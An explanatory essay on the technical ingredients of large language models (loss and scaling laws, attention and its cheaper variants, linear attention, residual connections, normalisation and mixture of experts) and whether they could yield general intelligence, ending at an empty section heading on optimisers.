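# Attention, Tensor Cores, Quantisation and the Other Ingredients of Deep Learning: Are They Enough for General Intelligence?

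## What a language model is made of, and what "enough" would mean

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns an ability by adjusting a very large set of numbers, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its best-known products, the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, depend on a fairly short list of inventions. Attention, which took its present form in 2017, lets each piece of a text draw information from other pieces. Tensor cores are circuits on a graphics chip that multiply small matrices in one step. Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Other methods keep very large networks trainable, or reward them for solving problems. Researchers disagree about whether larger amounts or better versions of these ingredients can produce general intelligence.

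### Networks, tokens and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplication. A single unit with inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1 multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. A layer does this for thousands of units at once, which amounts to multiplying the list of inputs by a matrix, a rectangular table of weights. Between matrices, the network applies a simple function whose graph is not a straight line, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero (so the −2 becomes 0). Without that step, a stack of a hundred matrices could do no more than one matrix. Training adjusts the weights, which are called the network's parameters. A matrix that turns a list of 8,000 numbers into another list of 8,000 holds 64 million weights, and a large model has many such matrices.

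A language model applies this machinery to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table converts each token into a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists, using attention to move information between them, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again.

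Training needs a measure of how wrong the model's probabilities were, called the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate", and the loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce large losses. The model's loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, about the uncertainty of a guess between two equally likely tokens.

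Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. The computer runs a batch of text through the network (the forward pass), then works backwards from the loss to find, for each parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly (the backward pass). It moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

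Training then moves on to the next batch. Nobody programs grammar, chemistry or Python into the network. It learns what it does about them because this helps it predict the next token.

Doing this over a very large body of text is called pretraining. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, and after that with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and gradient descent shifts it towards the attempts that scored well. Once the model is in use, its parameters ordinarily no longer change. It can draw on whatever text is in front of it, but a week of work on someone's accounts doesn't alter its parameters. This limitation comes up in nearly every argument about what current systems lack.

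Raschka's rough division is that pretraining supplies knowledge, later training makes it accessible, and the surrounding software applies it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the techniques on top are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor or, equivalently, a compressor. Prediction and compression are exactly equivalent mathematically, since a token with probability one half takes one bit to store and better predictions mean shorter files. But the mathematics does not establish the much larger claim that the intelligence comes mostly from this training.

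Loss has drawbacks as a measure. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that it covers only pretraining, which leaves out "at least half the picture", and that different tokenisers and data sets give different scores, which makes companies' figures hard to compare. Comparisons are much more reliable within one family of models tested on the same text. OpenAI has published such a series for 13 of its models, and Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

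### What training costs

The cost of a training run follows from the arithmetic above. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a network with N parameters needs about 2N operations. The backward pass takes about twice as many. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) estimates the FLOP needed for training as 6 × parameters × training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate leaves out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text, which is small for short texts and wide networks but not for very long texts.

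Three properties of a chip determine how fast it can do this work. Arithmetic speed is the number of operations it can perform per second. Memory size is the amount of data, including parameters, that it can hold in its own memory. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move data between that memory and its arithmetic circuits. A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 200 years for the run above. Ten thousand such chips, working together with no loss of speed, would need about a week.

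### Scaling laws

Kaplan and colleagues also found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as the model, the data or the compute grows, and that the exact shape of the network, deep and narrow or shallow and wide, matters little by comparison. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula of this sort, fitted to many training runs, is a scaling law. The version in common use is:

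L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. A, B and the exponents a and b come from the fit.

From such curves, Kaplan's team recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models, with only modest growth in data, and stopping training well before the loss levelled off. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should instead grow in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher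 but on about four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task they measured.

There are two possible explanations for why Kaplan's team went wrong, and both can be true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error to extrapolating from the early part of training runs, which favoured large models trained briefly. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points to a difference in how the teams counted parameters. Kaplan's team left the lookup tables out of N, while Hoffmann's team included them. This matters most in small models, where the tables hold a large share of the parameters.

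Chinchilla's own formula needed repair as well. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that the printed formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the Chinchilla team later confirmed, and rounding had made matters worse. Their own fit is:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

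The table applies it to three cases. The first has Gopher's size and 300 billion tokens, the usual amount at the time according to *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), DeepMind's summary of the Chinchilla work.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher's size | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
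| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |
| The example above | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.93 |

All three lie outside the range of the models used for the fit, and the floor of 1.82 is specific to one collection of text and one tokeniser, so the second decimal place is not very reliable. Even so, the figures show that Gopher's size reduced one penalty slightly but increased the other by more.

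To find the best split for a fixed compute C, we replace D by C/(6N) and set the derivative of L with respect to N to zero. The minimum comes where a × (size penalty) equals b × (data penalty), which Chinchilla very nearly satisfies, and the best N grows as C^(b/(a+b)). As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the fitted exponents a and b are close to each other, so this power is about one half. Four times the compute therefore calls for twice the parameters and twice the tokens, and the ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter.

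Switching from the first recipe to the second required no new chip or network design. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the switch had the same effect as using 1.75 times the compute for models the size of GPT-2, and 4 times the compute for models the size of Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for someone who wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget and does not mind what the model costs to run. A company with many users does mind, so it will train a smaller model on far more tokens than the rule advises, as in the example of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, where the ratio is over 200. The general form of the law has lasted better than this advice, though for years it had no explanation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws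 from the statistics of natural language*, offer the first theory that predicts the exponent for data. They derive it from two measurable properties of a language: how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how much each extra stretch of context reduces uncertainty about the next token.

Because the exponents are small, the penalties shrink slowly as parameters and data increase. In the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues, halving the size penalty takes about 7.3 times the parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about 6.7 times the tokens. Halving both takes roughly 49 times the compute.

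### General intelligence

No scaling law includes a term for intelligence, so someone has to decide which abilities count. Existing definitions differ, and whether deep learning's ingredients are enough depends on which one is used.

Here, general intelligence means the ability to match skilled people across nearly all cognitive work, including work that must be learned on the job. This is a demanding standard. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might come after artificial general intelligence (AGI), requires only the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. The study adds that the first system to reach that level will already be superhuman at many of those tasks, since current models are.

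*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes "a well-educated adult" as the reference and borrows the tests that psychologists use on people, scoring each ability separately. A high score on one ability cannot make up for the lack of another. The systems of 2025 failed by that standard, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) attributes the failure to an uneven profile, strong on knowledge but very weak on some basic functions, most of all long-term memory storage. Newer models may well score differently, but the example shows that the verdict can depend heavily on whether a definition averages the scores or requires every ability.

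François Chollet's objection to measuring intelligence by any list of tasks, recounted in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), is that enough training data can produce skill at almost anything, so a high score may not reflect an ability to reason about something new. Chollet would measure how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes a related measure, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, and rejects human standards altogether because human cognition is not really general. That is a fair objection to the word "general", but a weaker one to comparing machines with humans, because whether a machine can do the work that people do is a sensible question even if people are specialists of a kind. The clause about learning on the job addresses Chollet's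 objection, since a system that had every skill in the training data but could not learn another would fail.

### Three senses of "enough"

People who say that the present ingredients are enough, or are not, may be making any of three claims.

One claim is that scale alone is enough. Increasing the parameters, data and compute, with today's designs and training methods, would eventually produce general intelligence. This is the boldest of the three claims and the easiest to test. It also depends on which abilities appear at which loss, which the scaling law does not cover.

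A more moderate claim is that the ingredients are enough given further improvements of the same kind, such as a form of attention that needs less compute, a more compact number format or a better training recipe. Such improvements shift the scaling curve, so that the same compute gives better performance, as the change from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's did. Past progress makes this claim plausible. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many small changes that add up, and less to breakthroughs like the transformer, the attention-based network design introduced in 2017.

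Sceptics claim that general intelligence requires a new principle. They argue that a model could come very close to the floor E and still fall short, because predicting text or scoring well on set tasks is the wrong target or leaves out a faculty that people have.

The border between the second claim and the third is blurred, and some of the disagreement is about where to draw it. If a laboratory built a model that kept updating its parameters while it worked, and so remembered last week's accounts, one researcher would call that the missing principle and another would call it an upgrade. A workable rule is to count a change as the same kind of improvement if the system remains a network of matrix multiplications that gradient descent trains on predictions or on scored attempts. By that rule, the model that remembers the accounts is an upgrade, provided that gradient descent does the updating.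 A system that learned by another procedure, or reasoned outside any such network, would count as a new principle.

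## Attention: how it works, what it costs and how the cost was cut

Before 2017 most neural language models were recurrent. A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a state, a fixed-length list of numbers, which it recalculates at every step from the old state and the new token. The most successful kind was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997.

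Such networks were hard to scale. Step 500 needs the state from step 499, so a chip that could do thousands of multiplications at once sits mostly idle. The state also stays the same size however long the text is, so new information has to displace old. During training, the gradient travels back through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is typically 0.9, a hundred steps shrink the gradient to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, of its original size. If it is 1.1, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold. The LSTM's design slowed the shrinking but didn't stop it. The machine-learning blogger Beren considers unstable gradients a deeper problem than slowness, because no amount of hardware would have fixed them. They set a fairly strict limit on the length of text these networks could learn from.

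Attention began in 2014 as an addition to recurrent translation programs. Three years later, *Attention Is All You Need*, by Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, which has no recurrence. It alternates attention with small feed-forward networks that process each token separately. After three and a half days of training on eight graphics chips, it beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, the standard translation score. Any two tokens in a transformer are one step apart, however much text lies between them, so the signal no longer has to pass through a long chain of multiplications that could weaken it.

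### The attention operation

An attention layer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets how much information moves between them, and the value is the information that moves. In "Anna gave Tom the keys because he had lost his", training might produce a query for "he" that matches the key for "Tom". For a whole text at once, the formula is:

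Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key. QKᵀ is a table of the dot products of every query with every key. Each dot product multiplies the matching components of a query and a key and adds the results. Softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the row's total.

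With a query (1, 0), two keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and values 10 and 20, the dot products are 1 and 0. Dividing by √2 gives 0.71 and 0, and raising e to those powers gives 2.03 and 1. The weights are 2.03/3.03 = 0.67 and 1/3.03 = 0.33, so the output is 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 20 = 13.3. The first token's key matches the query, so its value gets about twice the weight of the second's.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a workable range. If the components of queries and keys vary randomly with a spread of about 1, their dot product has a spread of √d, which is about 11 for vectors of length 128. With scores that large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on one token and leaves almost no gradient to learn from.

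### Heads, masks and positions

One set of weights can express only one pattern of relevance, so each layer runs several copies of the operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. One head might link pronouns to names while another links closing brackets to opening ones. The layer joins the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another matrix.

A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it. The causal mask blocks access by setting the score between a token and any later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The mask also makes training efficient, because the chip can compute all 1,000 predictions for a 1,000-token text in one pass.

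Nothing in the formula depends on word order, apart from the mask. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) adds information about order by splitting each query and key into pairs of numbers and treating each pair as an arrow on a plane, which it turns by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of two arrows depends on the angle between them, so after turning it depends on how far apart the tokens are, not on where they are in the text. With a turn of 0.1 radians per token, two initially identical arrows of length 1 have a dot product of 1 at the same position and 0.54 when they are ten tokens apart. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so some are sensitive to small distances and others to large ones.

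Softmax makes the weights add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and trained models tend to put it on the first token. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, who multiplied attention's output by learned gates between 0 and 1. The first token's share of attention fell from 47% to under 5%, and training became more stable. Alibaba has since built such gates into its Qwen3-Next models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes another fix in OpenAI's two open-weight models, a learned extra term in the denominator of softmax. In the example above, an extra term of 1 would lower the weights to 0.50 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75 instead of 1.

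### Why long texts are expensive

For a text of n tokens, QKᵀ has n × n entries. Each entry is a dot product of two vectors of length d, which takes about 2d operations, and using the resulting weight to mix in a value takes about 2d more. A head therefore does about 4n²d operations, or half that if the program skips the masked pairs. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. FlashAttention, a way of arranging the calculation on the chip, avoids storing the full n × n table but doesn't change the number of pairs.

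In a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads of size 128, attention takes more computation than everything else once the text is longer than about 53,000 tokens. The parameters require 2N = 140 billion operations for each new token, whatever the length of the text, and attention adds 4 × 64 × 128 × 80, or about 2.6 million, for each earlier token. At 131,072 tokens attention takes about 2.5 times as many operations as everything else, and at a million tokens about 19 times as many.

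Memory is often the tighter limit. To generate a token, the model needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The causal mask ensures that these never change, since nothing about an earlier token depends on a later one, so the program calculates them once and stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. Its size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

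The 2 stands for one key and one value. With 80 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), this comes to 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 KB per token. A text of 131,072 tokens takes up 43 GB. With 64 key-value heads, the figures are eight times as large: 2.6 MB per token and 344 GB for the whole text, which is more than twice the 140 GB that the parameters take up at 16 bits.

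The chip has to read this whole cache for every token it generates. At 3 trillion bytes per second, 344 GB takes 115 milliseconds and 43 GB takes 14. All users share the same parameters, so a server can read them once to generate a token for each of many users, but each user's conversation has its own cache.

### Sharing keys and values

The step from 64 key-value heads to 8 in that example is grouped-query attention. Each group of eight heads keeps separate queries but shares one set of keys and values. This reduces variety, because the heads in a group can weight the same tokens differently but must compare their queries with identical keys. It saves almost no arithmetic, since every query is still compared with every earlier key, but it does reduce memory traffic. According to Beren, that reduction was large enough for grouped-query attention and related methods to extend context lengths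 from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands without new kinds of hardware.

Many models add a second economy, the sliding window. A layer with a window of 512 tokens computes attention over the last 512 only, and the program can discard anything older. Information from further back reaches such a layer only in so far as other layers have already carried it forward. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model alternates 128-token windows with full attention. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes five layers with 512-token windows to every one with full attention. The formula above gives the following sizes, if the models store 16-bit numbers:

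| | Layers that keep every token | Cache per token | Cache at 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, 64 key-value heads | 80 of 80 | 2,621 KB | 344 GB |
| Example, 8 key-value heads | 80 of 80 | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 13 of 78 | 53 KB | 7.0 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 18 of 36 | 37 KB | 4.8 GB |

The windows add well under 0.2 GB in either model. Microsoft's team also left position encoding out of the full-attention layers, where they found it made little difference to quality.

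### Latent attention

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, introduced a different method in 2024, called multi-head latent attention (MLA). The model multiplies each token's numbers by a matrix that compresses them into one short list, the latent vector c, and stores c instead of keys and values. Each head has its own matrix U for expanding c into a key, and another for expanding it into a value.

Expanding the whole cache again for every new token would be ruinously slow, but a piece of algebra makes it unnecessary. A head's score is the dot product of its query q with the expanded key Uc, and

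q · (Uc) = (Uᵀq) · c

The program therefore multiplies the query by Uᵀ once and compares the result directly with the stored vectors. A similar rearrangement works for the values. RoPE would interfere with these rearrangements because its rotation differs at each position and comes between q and U. To avoid this, the model stores a few extra numbers per token that carry the position separately.

DeepSeek-V3, the company's main model at the end of 2024, stores 576 numbers per token and layer, 512 for the latent vector and 64 for position. Separate keys and values for its 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers, and eight shared key-value heads of size 128 would take 2,048. However, all 128 heads must construct their keys and values from the same 512 numbers, and the dot products have 576 components instead of 192. The trade-off is usually worthwhile, because arithmetic circuits tend to be idle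 during generation while data is fetched.

### Sparse attention

Latent attention makes each stored entry smaller, but the model still reads all of them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a way of reading only some.

 For each new token, a small extra component called the indexer first scores every earlier token s:

I(s) = Σⱼ wⱼ × ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ)

The sum runs over the indexer's own heads. Each head has a short query qⱼ and a weight wⱼ that depends on the new token, and each earlier token has one short key kₛ. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and computes ordinary attention over only those. With a context of 131,072 tokens, this reduces the work in the main attention step to one sixty-fourth.

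To make this model, DeepSeek took an existing one with full attention, froze it, and trained only the indexer for 1,000 steps to reproduce full attention's pattern of weights. It then switched on the selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. The result performed about as well as its predecessor on DeepSeek's own tests and in blind votes by users, and four points better on an independent test of reasoning over long documents. The extra training might have made up for some loss from the sparsity, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of sparsity, but any remaining loss must be small.

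Unlike full attention, sparse attention doesn't guarantee that a relevant token gets read. If the indexer scores a crucial clause in a contract too low, that layer computes its output without the clause, although it stays in memory and may be selected at the next token. Sparse selection alone doesn't shrink the cache either. The indexer also still scores every pair of tokens, so computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text, though each pair takes less work. *IndexCache* (2026) notes that every layer repeats this scoring, which becomes a significant share of attention's computation in long texts, and proposes reusing one layer's selection in others. *ADIndex* (November 2026) still deals with the same problem.

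*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces both the cache and the scoring by merging neighbouring tokens. V4-Pro, the larger version, has two kinds of attention layer, which mostly alternate. One kind uses learned weights to merge every 4 tokens into a single entry, and an indexer picks 1,024 entries to read. The other merges every 128 tokens and reads all the entries. For a text of a million tokens, the first kind picks from 250,000 entries and the second reads about 7,800. Merging loses detail, so both kinds also read the last 128 tokens unmerged.

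At a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's arithmetic per token and 10% of its cache, even though it uses more parameters for each token. DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2% of what grouped-query attention with eight key-value heads of size 128 would need. For V4-Pro's 61 layers, that is roughly 5 GB instead of 250 GB. Part of the saving comes from storing most of the numbers in 8 bits.

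V4-Pro does well, though not perfectly, on MRCR, a test of finding particular items in a very long conversation. Its accuracy holds steady up to about 128,000 tokens and then declines. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, against 76.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, both since superseded. The gap to Claude cannot be attributed to the merging, because the models differ in many other ways and Anthropic has not published Claude's design.

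### Layers with a fixed state

A more radical remedy goes back to a state of fixed size. If we leave out softmax, attention's output for a query q is the sum of (q · kₛ) × vₛ over all earlier tokens. The query is a common factor, so the program can add up the products of keys and values first:

output = S q, where S = Σ vₛ kₛᵀ

Linear attention keeps a matrix S whose size does not depend on the length of the text. Each new token adds one product to S, so the computation per token is constant and no cache grows with the text.

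With the keys and values of the earlier example, S is 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0, 1) = (10, 20), and the query (1, 0) retrieves 10. If a third token arrives with the key (1, 0) again and the value 30, simple addition gives (40, 20), and the query retrieves 40, which was never stored. The delta rule corrects this by first reading the value the memory holds for the key, here 10, and adding only the 20 needed to reach 30, so the memory becomes (30, 20).

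Current versions also let old contents fade. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) compares two of them. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by one factor at each step, so a factor of 0.5 would turn (10, 20) into (5, 10). Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, has a separate factor for each component of the key and could turn (10, 20) into (5, 20), keeping one item while the other fades. Its full update is:

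new S = S D + β (v − S D k) kᵀ

D holds the fading factors, the bracket is the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for that key, and β sets how much of the correction to apply.

This resembles an LSTM but trains faster. Each update multiplies the old memory by something and adds something, and two such updates can be merged into one of the same form. For example, "halve it and add 3" followed by "halve it and add 1" is the same as "quarter it and add 2.5". A chip can therefore merge neighbouring steps in parallel, then merge the results, and so on. The closely related state-space models, such as Mamba, use the same trick.

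The memory's fixed size still limits these layers. A memory for keys of length 128 can hold at most 128 associations without interference, and a long document contains far more. Developers therefore mix these layers with ordinary attention. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers and full attention in the fourth.

The most careful comparison is in *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Moonshot trained models of 48 billion parameters with identical recipes, changing only the attention. The hybrid of KDA and latent attention beat latent attention alone on every task tested, with up to 75% less cache and up to six times the generation speed at a million tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, latent attention alone scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 47.9 and the hybrid with KDA scored 51.0. Moonshot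 was testing its own invention, but it then relied on that invention for a far more expensive model.

That model is Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of its 93 layers use KDA, 24 use latent attention, and none use position encoding. The KDA layers process tokens in order, which gives the model information about position. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked K3 fourth of 580 models, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), estimates that K3's scaling efficiency is about 2.5 times that of its predecessor, Kimi K2, but this figure covers every change to the design, the data and the training recipe, so nobody outside Moonshot can tell how much of the improvement came from attention.

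The fixed state also has practical drawbacks. It saves no memory in short conversations. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, puts the state of one KDA layer at about the size of a latent-attention cache for a few thousand tokens. The fixed state also makes it harder to reuse earlier work. When two requests begin with the same long document, a server with an ordinary cache can keep the document's keys and values and use them for both. A KDA layer overwrites its state at every token, so the server has to save copies at chosen points, such as the end of each prompt or every 32,000 tokens, and recalculate everything after the last copy.

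In November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which combines most of these remedies. It keeps the 69 KDA layers, but the other 24 now use DeepSeek's sparse attention over at most 2,048 positions. Only the indexers still compare each new token with the whole text. GLM-5.3-Flash, another recent open-weight model, uses a similar mixture. These changes count as upgrades under the rule that separates an upgrade from a new principle, because gradient descent trains every part, including the indexer.

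### Models without attention

Nobody has shown that a model without attention can match one with attention at large scale. The best controlled evidence is still fairly old and small. In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models of 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure state-space models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the text, such as looking up a number in a long phone book, or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks.

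Beren argues that this was to be expected, since a fixed state cannot replace a growing one unless everything added to the text is redundant. His argument is hard to dispute for perfect recall but less decisive for usefulness, because much of a long text is redundant for any given purpose, and a model with a fixed state could look things up in files, as people do. But such a model would have to select what to keep before the next question was asked, whereas a model with attention can make that selection afterwards.

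The laboratories with the strongest models do not publish their designs, so one of those models could in principle work without attention. The published designs are evidence against this. Between K3 and K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could have replaced more of the attention layers with KDA, but it kept all 24 and made them more efficient.

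## Residual connections, normalisation, mixture of experts and optimisers

Attention shortens the path between distant tokens, but every signal must still pass through the network's layers, and Kimi K3 has 93 of them. If each layer simply passed its output to the next, depth would cause the same problem that long sequences caused in recurrent networks, because the gradient would shrink or grow by some factor at every layer. With 100 layers, either the early ones would learn almost nothing or the updates would grow so large that training broke down. Shallow networks mostly avoid this problem because even a factor of 0.9 per layer leaves 28% of the gradient after 12 layers.

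### Adding instead of replacing

A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input:

new h = h + f(h)

Here h is a token's list of numbers and f is the layer, either attention or a feed-forward network. Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft introduced the method for image recognition in 2015, and the transformer has used it from the start. The method makes h a running sum, called the residual stream. The sum starts as the token's entry in the lookup table, and each layer adds one term.

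A small change in h now reaches the next layer both directly and through f. If we treat each layer as a single number, it multiplies the gradient by 1 + a, where a is the factor for f alone. Two layers give (1 + a)(1 + b) = 1 + a + b + ab, and the 1 remains however many layers are added. If a is 0.01 in every layer, a plain stack of 100 layers would shrink the gradient to 10^−200 of its size, whereas residual connections would multiply it by 1.01^100, or about 2.7. But if a were 0.9, they would multiply it by 1.9^100, or about 10^28, so the method works only while each layer's contribution stays small compared with the running sum.

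### Keeping the numbers in range

Layer normalisation rescales a token's list before it enters a layer, so that the layer always receives numbers of about the same size. The usual version today, RMSNorm, divides the list by the square root of its mean square and multiplies each component by a learned scale g:

output = g × x / √(mean of x²)

For the list (3, 4), the mean square is 12.5 and its root is 3.54, so with g = 1 the output is (0.85, 1.13). The list (30, 40) gives the same output. Most language models normalise only each layer's input and not the running sum, so the gradient can still pass directly through the sum. Microsoft AI also normalises each layer's output before adding it to the sum.

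Attention scores need a separate safeguard. Softmax weights depend on the differences between scores, so a token whose score is 5 higher than another's gets about 150 times the weight, and one whose score is 50 higher gets 5 × 10^21 times the weight. Training can sharpen a head's focus by making its queries and keys longer, and the attention formula doesn't limit their length. Eventually the scores exceed what the number format can handle, or softmax saturates, and the loss jumps.

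Query-key normalisation prevents this by applying RMSNorm to every query and key before the dot product. A normalised vector of 128 components has length √128, so no dot product can exceed 128, and after the usual division by √128 no score can exceed 11.3, though the learned scales can loosen this limit. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) instead uses an optimiser with a step called QK-clip, which shrinks the matrices that produce queries and keys whenever a score passes a set limit. The model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

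### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer every token passes through every parameter of the feed-forward networks, which hold most of the model's weights. A mixture of experts splits such a network into many smaller ones and runs only a few of them for each token. The steps are:

1. A small matrix, the router, turns the token's list into one score per expert.
2. The program keeps the k experts with the highest scores.
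3. Those experts process the token.
4. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Raising e to the two highest scores gives 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives a weight of 0.73 for the first expert's output and 0.27 for the second's. The model doesn't run the other two experts for this token. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

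Without correction, routing tends to collapse onto a few experts. An expert that does well early receives more tokens, so it gets more training, improves and receives more tokens still. The imbalance also wastes time, because the experts are on different chips and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

One remedy adds a penalty to the loss. The program multiplies each expert's share of the tokens by the average probability the router gave that expert, adds up these products, and multiplies the sum by the number of experts. With four experts, equal use gives a penalty of 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1, and sending everything to one expert gives 4. DeepSeek-V3 instead adds a bias to each expert's score, which rises while the expert is underused and falls while it is overused. In the example, a bias of 1.5 on the third expert would lift it above the second. The bias affects only the choice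 of experts, not the weights of their outputs.

The evidence on which remedy is better is mixed. The Russian company Yandex, in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), reports better benchmark scores after replacing the penalty with biases. Microsoft AI found little difference, as long as the program counts the load over the whole batch rather than separately on each chip.

The saving comes from the gap between total parameters and active ones, which are those that take part in processing a given token:

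| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 3.1% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 35 billion | 1 trillion | 3.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 3.7% |

*Kimi K3* runs 16 of its 896 experts for each token, or 1.8%. The share of its parameters that are active is higher, about 3.7%, because attention and some other parts run for every token. At 2 operations per active parameter, the model needs about 208 billion operations per token, not counting attention over earlier tokens. It would need 5.6 trillion if it used all its parameters.

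Memory use doesn't fall in the same way, because all 2.8 trillion parameters have to be stored, which would take 5.6 TB at 16 bits each. A busy server also has to read most of them, since different tokens need different experts. If experts were chosen at random, 100 tokens processed together would use about 83% of the experts in each of K3's expert layers.

### Adam and Muon

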